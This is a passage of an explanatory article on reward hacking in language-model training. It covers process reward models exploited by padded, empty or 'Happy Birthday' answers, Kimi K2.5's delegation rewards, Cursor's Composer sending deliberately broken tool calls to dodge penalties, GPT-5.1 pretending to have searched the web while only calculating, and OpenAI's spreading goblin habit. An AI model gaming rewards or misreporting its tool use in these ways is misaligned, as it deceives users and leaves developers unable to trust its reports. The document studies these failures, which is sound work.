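| Establish formula | 0.96 |
| Plug numbers into formula | 0.94 |
| Solve | 0.93 |
| (many more steps) | |
| An emoji | 0.20 |
| "ready" | 0.12 |
| "nothing" | 0.13 |

The first five steps add up to 4.78 points, almost as much as a correct answer. They read like the headings of a solution, with no formulas or numbers. The whole response earned 146.42 points, and no step can earn more than 1, so the model must have written well over a hundred more steps. This padding displaced the task because it earned far more than a correct five-step solution, which could have earned 10 points at most.

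Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions, and the model got worse in later passes. With the success reward alone, accuracy rose to 30.6%.

Rescaling the step scores to a standard average and spread, as DeepSeek's researchers had done for an earlier mathematics model, only delayed the problem. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes but fell to 12.4% after five, so a developer who stopped checking after two would have thought the method was safe.

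To confirm the cause, Gao and colleagues took a correct solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards and padded it by hand, either with lines such as "Step done" or by repeating a step from the middle. The total PRM score rose far above the original's. Two common precautions did not fully solve the problem. With a fixed penalty for each step, padded solutions still scored higher. Averaging the scores over the number of steps worked better, but still gave a higher score to a solution that repeated its last sentence enough times.

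### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ (eta) from every score and then removes anything positive:

$$\text{reward for step } k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, for example, all five headings in the table would receive 0 and "ready" would receive −0.78. Since no step can receive a positive reward, padding cannot raise the total. But the empty headings are still not penalized, and a short solution has fewer steps that could be penalized than a long one.

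The second repair, Delta, pays for each step's score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no process reward, because the success reward already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. For a five-step solution, the process rewards add up to

$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + (r_3 - r_4) + r_4 = r_1$$

Every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The five headings would earn 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0, for a total of 0.98. A 150-step solution that started with the same heading would also earn 0.98.

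When the sum starts at any step $k$ before the last, all the step scores except $r_k$ cancel, so the return from that step is $r_k$ plus the reward for a correct answer. This has the same effect as setting the discount factor to zero for the step scores while leaving the success reward undiscounted. With a discount factor of zero, Knox and Stone's virtual robots also stopped looping to collect reward, but they stopped taking the goal into account as well.

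As in potential-based shaping, intermediate terms cancel when Delta's rewards are summed, which removes the incentive to write more steps. But Delta can still change which step is best, because a step with a higher score gets a higher return. If a vague line scoring 0.98 and a real attempt scoring 0.7 lead to a correct answer equally often, the vague line gets the higher return, so the model still has some incentive to write vague steps.

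On MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% for the success reward alone. The combined version solved 43 more of the standard test's 5,000 problems, which could be luck in a single training run. The results across six models are more convincing. Gao and colleagues trained each model with and without the repaired process rewards. When tested with some randomness in word choice, all six scored higher with the repaired rewards, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. When the models always chose the most likely word, five of the six did better. The repairs clearly prevented the collapse, but the repaired rewards improved results only slightly over the success reward alone.

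### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues blamed the adding up itself and borrowed the rule that developers use for picking answers. In their method, called PURE, a solution is worth only as much as its worst step. If the worst step is number $w$ out of $n$, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

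Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, because they led to it. Steps after it get nothing. Their PRM gives negative scores to steps that it rates as wrong, so an invented four-step solution might look like this:

| Step | Score | Return if scores are added | Return under the worst-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans the solution | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 2. Correct algebra | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
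| 3. Makes a mistake | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 4. Continues from the mistake | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding the scores gives every step a positive return, including the mistake. The plan has the highest return, although the solution fails. Ten more lines scoring 0.5 each would add 5 points to the returns in the third column but would not change those in the last column.

To avoid rewriting the training software, Cheng and colleagues approximate the rule by reweighting the scores and then adding them as usual:

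$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction gives more weight to lower scores, especially when $T$ is small. With $T = 0.1$, the value they used, the mistake in the table gets 99.98% of the weight. The reweighted scores are then about 0, 0, −0.4 and 0. The last column shows the sum of these scores from each step onwards.

A nine-step solution from one of their own runs shows the same contrast. The first three steps were a plan for rotating a complex number, and the other six were a flawed attempt to carry it out. When the scores were added, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every later step had a negative return. Training on these returns would therefore have taught the model to plan and then stop. Under the worst-step rule, all nine returns were negative, with the lowest at the first mistake.

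### What the models did instead of solving

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of failure:

- **Planning without solving.** This happened when they added the scores, for the reason just given.
- **One enormous step.** They compared each response with the average process reward per step in other responses to the same question. This comparison counted against a response once for every step it contained, so the model put everything into a single very long step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to check. Averaging over units of text instead of steps fixed this.
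- **No solution at all.** The model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A PRM reads from left to right, so it scores a polite opening without taking into account that no mathematics will follow.

The last failure appeared in every run that relied on process rewards alone, even with the worst-step rule. In one run it began at update 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The rule may encourage such short solutions, since adding a step can lower a solution's worst score but never raise it.

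To remedy this, they added an outcome reward for a random tenth of the problems, about 800 of 8,000. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Process rewards only | Process rewards, plus outcome reward on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
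| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

For the last model with process rewards only, Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3%, but the five scores they list average 48.3%. That model's rise to 53.3% with the mixture of rewards comes almost entirely from AMC23, a test of 40 problems, on which it solved nine more than with either reward alone. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged about 46% with the mixture and about 45% with either reward alone. The other two models improved more evenly. These figures all come from the best saved version of each model, so for the runs with process rewards only, the table leaves out what happened after the collapse.

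The clearer benefit was faster training. On one benchmark, models trained with process rewards needed about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of models trained with the outcome reward.

Outcome rewards can also be exploited. In a separate run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards and kept the outcome reward on a tenth of the problems. Long, repetitive responses were already common, but the answer checker had marked them all wrong until update 361, when it began to accept some as correct. Those responses earned the full outcome reward, the PRM did not give them low scores, and training had collapsed by update 365. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the outcome reward from responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

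### The same method with two different PRMs

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reran the worst-step method on the same three models with two new PRMs. They trained one on the human labels in PRM800K and the other on the same solutions without the labels. For the unsupervised PRM, they gave a language model each solution with a plus sign after every step up to some point and a minus sign after the next step, then measured the probability the model assigned to those signs. The PRM learned to place the first error in each solution where the signs were most probable, with the probabilities assessed jointly over a batch of solutions.

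The PRM with human labels failed on all three models, even with an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 updates. The models eventually gave blank or nearly blank answers, which the PRM scored at about 0.65.

This contradicts the finding of Cheng and colleagues, for whom the remedy worked, and some arithmetic suggests why the remedy is fragile. Suppose a model solves 70% of its training problems, and only a tenth of the problems offer 1 point for a correct answer. The outcome reward is worth an average of only 0.07 points per problem. The model gains by giving a blank answer if that raises its process reward by more than 0.07 points. Whether it does depends on the PRM, and the two groups used different PRMs.

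The unsupervised PRM did much better. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed their training on its scores alone with no sign of reward hacking. Across three benchmarks, the smaller model scored about 4 points higher than the same model trained on outcomes, and the larger one about 2 points higher.

It took about 100 updates, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B still learned to exploit the reward. Asked to solve $|2n-7|=3$, it correctly split the equation into two cases and stopped. The process reward model (PRM) scored this 0.99. Qwen had learned to write a correct first step instead of solving the problem, and unlike a blank response, that step would look sensible to anyone who read only the beginning.

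Gadetsky and colleagues then tested whether the labels or the training procedure had caused the difference. They trained a third PRM with the ordinary supervised procedure, but on labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. The model stopped giving blank answers and instead wrote a whole solution as one long step, which is correct in the published example. The earlier supervised PRM had apparently learned to reward blank text from the human labels, although it is unclear what in the labels caused this.

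### The case against process rewards

DeepSeek classed process reward models (PRMs) as an unsuccessful attempt in its work on DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model released in 2025. Its developers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They also expected a PRM to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up with the model would have made training more expensive and complicated. The later experiments support the concern about reward hacking, but also show that its timing and form depend heavily on how developers combine the step scores and which PRM they use.

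Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report a broader negative result in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three small models on logic puzzles and on chains of equations about restaurant prices, half of which lacked the information needed for an answer. They tried several ways of dividing the reasoning into steps and weighting the process rewards, and took the scores from a language model, fixed rules or a measure of the model's uncertainty. None of these designs gave a useful learning signal on either kind of puzzle. They published no figures for these attempts, so readers can't tell whether any came close. They also found that a plausible reward for one kind of puzzle didn't transfer to the other.

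The outcome reward did no better on the price puzzles. All three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which was correct for exactly half the puzzles. They had almost never solved an answerable puzzle, so there were few correct solutions to reward. Liu and colleagues got better results by adding a correct worked solution to each batch of attempts. Qwen-3-1.7B then rose from 50% to 99.3%, while the other two models reached only 61% and 66%. This method is similar to starting the robot arm close to a finished stack, and both require someone to already have a solution.

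### The case for them

Setlur and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping process rewards but basing them on progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. They estimate that chance by having a second model continue from that step. If $P_k$ is the chance after step $k$, the step earns $P_k - P_{k-1}$. A step that raises the chance from 30% to 50% earns 0.2, and an empty heading earns about zero. Over a whole solution, the rewards add up to $P_n - P_0$ because the intermediate values cancel, as they do with potential-based rewards. The method depends on good estimates of these chances, which take many trial continuations to produce.

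Another approach, PRIME, avoids step labels. It trains a reward model only on whether final answers are correct, then rewards each word according to how much more probable it is under that model than under a fixed reference model. These implicit process rewards still require correct answers for training, but developers can keep updating the reward model on the solutions that the language model is currently writing, so it doesn't have to extrapolate as far. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a language model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9% on the five benchmarks, while two models trained from the same starting point on outcomes alone averaged 48.0% and 48.3%. This suggests that implicit process rewards do no harm but offer little advantage.

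Larger claims concern the amount of training data needed. In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM whose target for each step depends partly on its own estimate for later steps, so that scores change less abruptly from one step to the next. They then rewarded the language model with a weighted average of the PRM's score and the outcome reward. With 2,500 training problems, this matched what comparison methods achieved with 50,100. As in Dota 2 and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the main gain is faster learning.

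The most striking positive result is also the narrowest, covering a single competition problem. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The model found the answer, 117, in about 4% of its attempts before training and in 10.2% after training with an outcome reward. When they then rewarded five milestones on the way to the solution, with much larger rewards for the later ones, success rose to 92.2%.

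This is good evidence that accurate process rewards can lead a model to a solution it would rarely find by itself. Some of its successful solutions took a different route from the reference solution. But the researchers knew the solution in advance, wrote the milestones for that one problem, and tested the model on the problem it had trained on. A general process reward model has to score steps in problems without being given the solutions.

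The same experiments also produced two partial successes. In the first, Clay and colleagues began with a model that they had deliberately trained away from the correct answer. With milestone rewards, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem. It earned reward for intermediate steps, much like the robot arm that held the brick without stacking it. Finishing would have earned more, but a larger reward for the answer would not have helped until the model found the answer at least occasionally.

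In the second case, the task was to write out a film quotation exactly. A small model began by succeeding in about 0.5% of attempts, so it had almost no successes to learn from. A reward for exact matches raised its success rate to only 10%, while partial credit for getting close raised it to nearly 50%. The result reversed when the researchers first taught the model the quotation, so that it already succeeded 14% of the time. The reward for exact matches then raised the rate to 98.7%. The rate ended lower with partial credit, probably because a near miss earned almost as much as the exact words.

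### What developers use now

Most published training methods still reward only the outcome. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the typical setup as zero reward for every intermediate step and a single reward at the end. That final reward comes from an answer check, a set of software tests or a model that rates the whole response. The two most common learning algorithms don't need step scores. They are PPO, which Gao and colleagues used, and GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question.

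Earlier practice was more mixed. In 2024, a year before it rejected PRMs in its R1 report, DeepSeek trained a mathematics model with the rescaled step scores that later failed in tests by Gao and colleagues. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, also from 2024, added a score for the whole solution, based on a trained model's estimate of whether the final answer was right. Yang and colleagues treat PRMs as an established alternative, but they describe the typical arrangement, and a particular company's unpublished training may differ.

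A developer who leaves step scores out of the reward can still use a PRM to choose among finished answers, guide a search through possible next steps, or filter the solutions that a model will later learn to imitate. Filtering puts some of the PRM's preferences back into training, because the model imitates the solutions the PRM selected. But the filter works on a fixed set of solutions, so the model that writes them isn't rewarded for padding them to raise their scores. The pressure to pad solutions returns if developers repeat the cycle, with each new model writing the next set for the same PRM to filter.

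## Rewards for tool use, delegation and style in deployed models

Developers can train a language model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding only the final answer. A commercial assistant also has to call tools, delegate work to other agents and write in a tolerable style. Checking the final answer covers little of this, so developers add rewards for these things too. Moonshot AI, Cursor and OpenAI have each described what they rewarded or what went wrong, including two separate cases from OpenAI.

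Unlike the experiments on mathematics models, the companies' accounts concern systems that the public uses. But each company chose what to publish, and it usually wanted to fix the problem more than to isolate its cause.

### Kimi K2.5 and the reward for delegating

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026, can divide a job among up to 100 subagents. One model, the orchestrator, creates the subagents, gives each a subtask and combines their results. If the job is to search many websites, the subagents can work at the same time and finish much sooner than one agent could.

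The Kimi team (2026), which built the model, trained only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on fixed, earlier versions of the model. Some subagents can work well and others badly whether or not the final answer is correct, so the outcome would have been a poor guide to which subagent needed correcting.

The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

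The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, is the outcome reward, and the other two are subgoal rewards. The orchestrator earns $r_{\text{parallel}}$ for creating subagents and $r_{\text{finish}}$ for the proportion of subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the subgoal rewards count.

The reward for creating subagents is meant to prevent serial collapse, Kimi's term for the orchestrator falling back on doing everything itself. An orchestrator with no practice at delegating will probably divide the work badly and get worse answers than it would alone. The outcome reward then trains it to stop delegating before it has learned how. Much the same thing happened with the robot arm that held its brick instead of trying to stack it.

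But an orchestrator rewarded for creating subagents can earn that reward by creating many of them without dividing the task usefully. Kimi's term for this is spurious parallelism. The finish reward is meant to prevent it, because a subagent with no workable subtask has nothing to complete.

An invented example shows how far that works. Suppose the orchestrator can create at most 20 subagents, and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is the number it creates divided by 20. Both weights are 0.5, and a correct final answer earns 1 point. The table gives the average reward for four strategies.

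| What the orchestrator does | Correct answers | Outcome reward only | Plus creation reward | Plus both extra rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gives 4 subagents useful subtasks, of which they finish 90% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| Gives 20 subagents subtasks they can't finish | 30% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gives 20 subagents trivial subtasks | 30% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.30 |

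With only the reward for creating subagents, pointless subagents earn more than useful ones. Adding a reward for finishing subtasks makes a useful division of the task earn more than impossible subtasks, but trivial subtasks then earn the most because subagents can always finish them.

*Recursive Agent Optimization*, a paper from May 2026, compares different bonuses for delegation in a simulated crafting game. When the bonus depended on how many subagents succeeded, the agent launched many of them on easy subtasks that the job didn't require, and both their number and the time per training step grew out of control. Kimi's finish reward might not have prevented this displacement. It depends on the proportion of subtasks finished, not the number, so extra subagents can't raise it, but they can still raise the other term in Kimi's reward.

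### Reducing the extra rewards to zero

As a further safeguard, Kimi reduced both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training. By the end, only the outcome reward remained, and in the invented example the useful division then earns the most. Kimi's model announcement describes this as encouraging parallel work early on and gradually shifting the emphasis to success at the task. Skinner's dog trainer also phased out early rewards. OpenAI Five's subgoal rewards shrank too, but they shrank within each match and returned to full size at the start of the next.

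An orchestrator may continue to create trivial subtasks after the rewards for delegation are removed, because the outcome reward can't favour a better approach until the orchestrator tries one. If the weights on the delegation rewards fall too early, the orchestrator may go back to working alone. If they fall too late, there may be little training left in which to unlearn the trivial subtasks.

Kimi also changed how it counted time. It limited the orchestrator's "critical steps", which it defined as

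$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

For each stage $t$ of the job, this count adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator spends one step launching three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents take 53 in total. Splitting the longest subtask into two halves of 15 steps reduces the count to 16. Adding ten idle subagents leaves it unchanged. The limit therefore gives the orchestrator a reason to divide work well, but it doesn't penalise idle subagents, so the orchestrator could still earn the creation reward by adding them for as long as that reward lasted.

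In the published results, accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose smoothly during training. On wide searches, the swarm had an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. F1 combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found. The swarm was also up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

Because those figures compare many agents with one, they show that delegating helped, but not that reducing the weights kept the delegation useful. Showing that would require a comparison with a model trained on constant weights. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) notes that Moonshot's public material lacks the exact schedules and enough detail about ablations, which are runs that leave out one component to see what it contributed. Without the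 schedules, outsiders can't check whether parallel work kept increasing after the creation reward ended. Such an increase would have been fairly strong evidence that the orchestrator delegated because it helped.

The technical report labels $r_{\text{parallel}}$ an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for creating subagents, and describes serial collapse as the orchestrator defaulting to a single agent. Later summaries describe the reward differently. Zhang writes that it rewards a real speedup over working serially. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, a help page for the next version, calls it a reward for true parallelism, and describes serial collapse as handing everything to one subagent. Idle subagents can't produce a speedup, so if Kimi had rewarded speed, spurious parallelism would have earned nothing from that term, and the finish reward would have been far less necessary.

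Other groups have compared smaller systems trained with and without a particular reward. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), a model earned an extra reward for using a variety of tools. Without that reward, the model settled early on a few familiar sequences of tools and was less accurate. With it, the model improved. It also did not accumulate needless tool calls, which the researchers attribute to a second reward for efficiency.

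The other comparison, *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), describes tests in which researchers removed or altered parts of an agent's reward one at a time. Training collapsed when correctness, measured by F1, was the only reward, but not with the full set of rewards. Of four changes to how the rewards were combined, fixing their weights gave the worst result. This supports the view of Kimi's developers that the timing of extra rewards matters, although one result from another agent can't settle whether Kimi's schedule was necessary. The researchers also hadn't finished testing the individual rewards. One test had run out of memory at step 618, and they had paused another because of its cost.

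### How Composer avoided penalties

Cursor makes a programming tool with its own AI model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training the model on users' reactions. Cursor releases a version, turns the reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new version several times a day.

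Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to send a deliberately broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, which spared it the negative reward.

Suppose a model gains 1 point for success, loses 1 point for failure, and succeeds with probability $p$. An honest attempt scores $2p-1$ on average. A broken call scores zero because the example is discarded, so it is the better choice whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.2$, an honest attempt loses 0.6 points on average. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call then loses a full point, so even an attempt that will probably fail scores better on average.

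Jackson and colleagues don't explain how a model could learn from examples that its developers discarded, but penalties on other responses could be the cause. When training makes a penalised response less likely, other responses, including broken calls, become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1. If Cursor discarded every broken call, nothing in training would push their probability back down.

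Cursor's Composer model learned a similar way to avoid penalties when editing code. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code that it didn't write couldn't lower its score, and it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. The rate of editing would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward.

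Both behaviours are reward hacking, but neither is displacement by a rewarded subgoal. Cursor penalised some kinds of failure but not others, and Composer shifted to the unpenalised ones. Cursor never rewarded broken calls or questions as steps towards working code, unlike the trainer who rewarded Spock the dolphin for scraps of paper. Lowering a subgoal reward would not have fixed either behaviour, because the problem was the failures Cursor didn't penalise.

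Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the reward comes from real users, who complain when the work isn't done, and that each hack then serves as a bug report. This is plausible for failures that users can see and that count towards the reward. But in both of Cursor's examples, the model had found a response whose bad consequences weren't counted in the reward. More user feedback of the same kind would not have corrected this, so Cursor's staff had to find and fix the omission.

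The account doesn't say how often Composer sent broken calls or asked needless questions, and it doesn't describe the quirk or the revised reward. Cursor does report that in tests of real-time training on Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Those figures are for the whole method, so they don't show what effect either fix had.

### Small rewards for good manners

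Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model, built by further training Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 received extra reward for coding style and communication, and a penalty for misusing tools, for example by making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. A model could avoid that penalty by finishing the items or by never making a list.

During training, Composer 2 began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments and drifted towards using only its terminal tool. Cursor watched for such habits and sometimes added rewards to counter them.

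The reasoning in comments may have had something to do with a penalty for length. Cursor wanted quick answers to easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones, so it subtracted

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $x$ is a weighted total of the text the model writes, its tool calls and its turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the first three units of effort cost 2 points, but three more units after the first 99 cost only about 0.3. If text in a comment carried less weight than ordinary reasoning, moving the reasoning into comments would have reduced the penalty. Cursor reports the habit without giving a cause, so this is only a guess. It does credit the penalty with a useful result, which is that the model learned to make several tool calls at once.

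Even a tiny reward for style can have a large effect, depending on the learning algorithm. GRPO, for example, scores each attempt at a task by how far its reward is from the group's average, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight attempts all produce correct code, and four of them earn an extra 0.01 for style. Each reward is then 0.005 from the average, and the standard deviation is also 0.005, so the four attempts with the bonus score +1 and the others score −1. Four correct and four wrong attempts, with rewards of 1 and 0, would get the same scores, so the model would learn as strongly from the small style bonus as from the difference between working and broken code. Cursor left out the division for this reason.

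Cursor also chose not to reward Composer 2's summaries separately. On long jobs, the model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model wrote, including the summaries, so a summary is rewarded only if the job turns out well. A separate score for summaries could have encouraged ones that look thorough but omit what the model needs next.

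A single final reward becomes less informative as jobs get longer. Composer 2.5's runs can last hundreds of thousands of tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), so Cursor added written feedback on particular points in a run.

### GPT-5.1's calculator searches

What OpenAI calls calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The model used its browser tool to do a calculation while acting as though it had searched the web. Someone who asked for a fact that needed checking could therefore get an answer that seemed to be based on a search but wasn't.

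OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes calculator hacking as reward hacking and reports that it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in a study of four GPT-5 models. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 turns, so GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking was presumably higher.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues behind the post, is about forecasting such behaviour and doesn't identify the reward that produced it. The behaviour could have come from a reward for using the browser or a penalty for missing citations. If OpenAI rewarded browser use, a calculation would have been an easy way to collect the reward, and the rewarded step would have displaced the search it was supposed to lead to. If OpenAI penalised missing citations, a calculation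 might have been a way to avoid the penalty, much like Composer's broken calls. The behaviour's label in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", fits the second explanation better, but it is weak evidence of the cause.

Calculator hacking became much rarer in the next model, GPT-5.2, which did it in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that deception of all kinds also fell, from 7.7% of production traffic for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Those figures include invented facts and false claims about tools, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer calculator searches.

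Williams and colleagues then tried to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. They took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each off after a user's message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate after release was 35.2.

This was the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4, about 21-fold. The forecast predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled from GPT-5.2's level. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

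To find out why, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own users. Most of the error remained, which suggests that it didn't come mainly from people asking GPT-5.4 different things. They concluded that the simulation didn't reproduce the real conditions well enough, and they suspect the main problem was a difference in how they generated the replies. Calculator hacking depends on what the model does with a live tool, so an imperfect copy of that setting could easily miss it.

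The rise from 11.0 to 35.2 could have happened without the original cause returning. GPT-5.4 could have inherited the habit through its training data, learned it from a new reward, or encountered more situations that provoked it. Distinguishing these explanations would require training runs that differ in only one reward, but Williams and colleagues aimed to measure the behaviour rather than explain it.

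They also report that an automated search of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. That is encouraging, but they ran the search after the release, and the result covers one fairly common behaviour, so a similar search could have missed a rarer one.

### The goblins

OpenAI's other case began with a reward for style rather than for a subgoal. It is relevant here because the rewarded habit spread to conversations where OpenAI had never rewarded it.

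After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increases did not seem alarming, and mentioning a goblin in a metaphor rarely makes an answer worse. References to such creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced their origin.

ChatGPT then offered users a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy. Its instructions called for playful language, which explains part of the pattern. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT's output.

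OpenAI then used Codex, its programming agent, to compare the rewards for training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs on the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher, but even a small difference could have been enough to make the words more common, because reinforcement learning repeats the preference over many updates.

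That explains the goblins in Nerdy's responses. But the words also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, even though OpenAI applied the reward only when those instructions were present. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The absolute increases could still have been very different, because if both rates double, one that starts 78 times higher also grows by 78 times as much.

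A second process probably kept the habit going. Developers often use responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the text it is given. Rewarding playful responses, some of which mentioned goblins, led the model to mention goblins more often. When such responses became fine-tuning examples, a model could also learn the habit by imitating them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

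As a hypothetical example of this loop, suppose 1% of a model's responses mention goblins and rewarded training doubles the rate. If every new model starts from clean data, each one goes from 1% to 2%. If each model instead starts by imitating its predecessor's responses, the rate rises to 2% in the first model, 4% in the second and 8% in the third. If the developer then removes the reward but keeps reusing the responses, the next model starts at 8%, and nothing in its training pushes the rate back towards 1%.

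OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop doesn't mean that the model had unlearned anything, because if two thirds of the mentions came from Nerdy, withdrawing it could remove most of them without any change to the model.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after OpenAI retired Nerdy. The habit therefore persisted outside the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. It is less clear whether the habit also persisted without the reward, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training may have included the faulty reward, the contaminated examples or both.

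For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples that contained the creature words. These changes should work if OpenAI's explanation is right, but the report describes no model trained after them. Because OpenAI made both changes together, a drop in mentions of goblins would not show which change caused it. Training one model with only the reward removed and another with only the examples filtered would show the effect of each change.

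GPT-5.5 needed a quicker remedy, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that discourages the model from mentioning goblins. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the instruction.

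## Which conditions predict displacement

The table compares the cases on the same four questions. The last five rows are successes.

| Case | What earned reward | Did the substitute pay more than the task? | Did it last without pay? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon rubbing coins | Dropping coins into a box | No | Yes, and it grew | Trainers dropped the act |
| Pigs rooting coins | Delivering four or five coins | No | Yes, and it grew | No known remedy |
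| Chickens dragging capsules | Pecking capsules out to customers | No | Yes | No known remedy |
| Chickens chasing the ball | Pulling a loop to swing a bat | No | Unknown | Putting the cage back |
| Chickens scratching a platform | Standing still on it | No, the same | Yes, and it grew | Trainers kept it |
| Rats chewing balls | Depositing a ball | No | Yes | Changes to the equipment |
| Pigeons pecking a key that cancels food | Leaving the key alone | No | Yes | A larger key prevents it |
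| Spock tearing up litter | Each scrap, whatever its size | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nim's repetitive signing | Any one suitable sign | No, but it took less effort | Unknown | Relaxed conversation reduced it |
| Detection dogs' false alerts | Correct alerts | Depends on the set-up | Unknown | Blank trials and pay for passes may help |
| Circling bicycle | Riding towards the goal | Probably | Unknown | Unclear, but a later agent arrived |
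| Soccer player touching the ball | Each touch | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Programs taught as virtual dogs | Each step along the path | Yes, for patient learners | Unknown | Learners that infer the teacher's aim |
| Circling boat | Hitting targets | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
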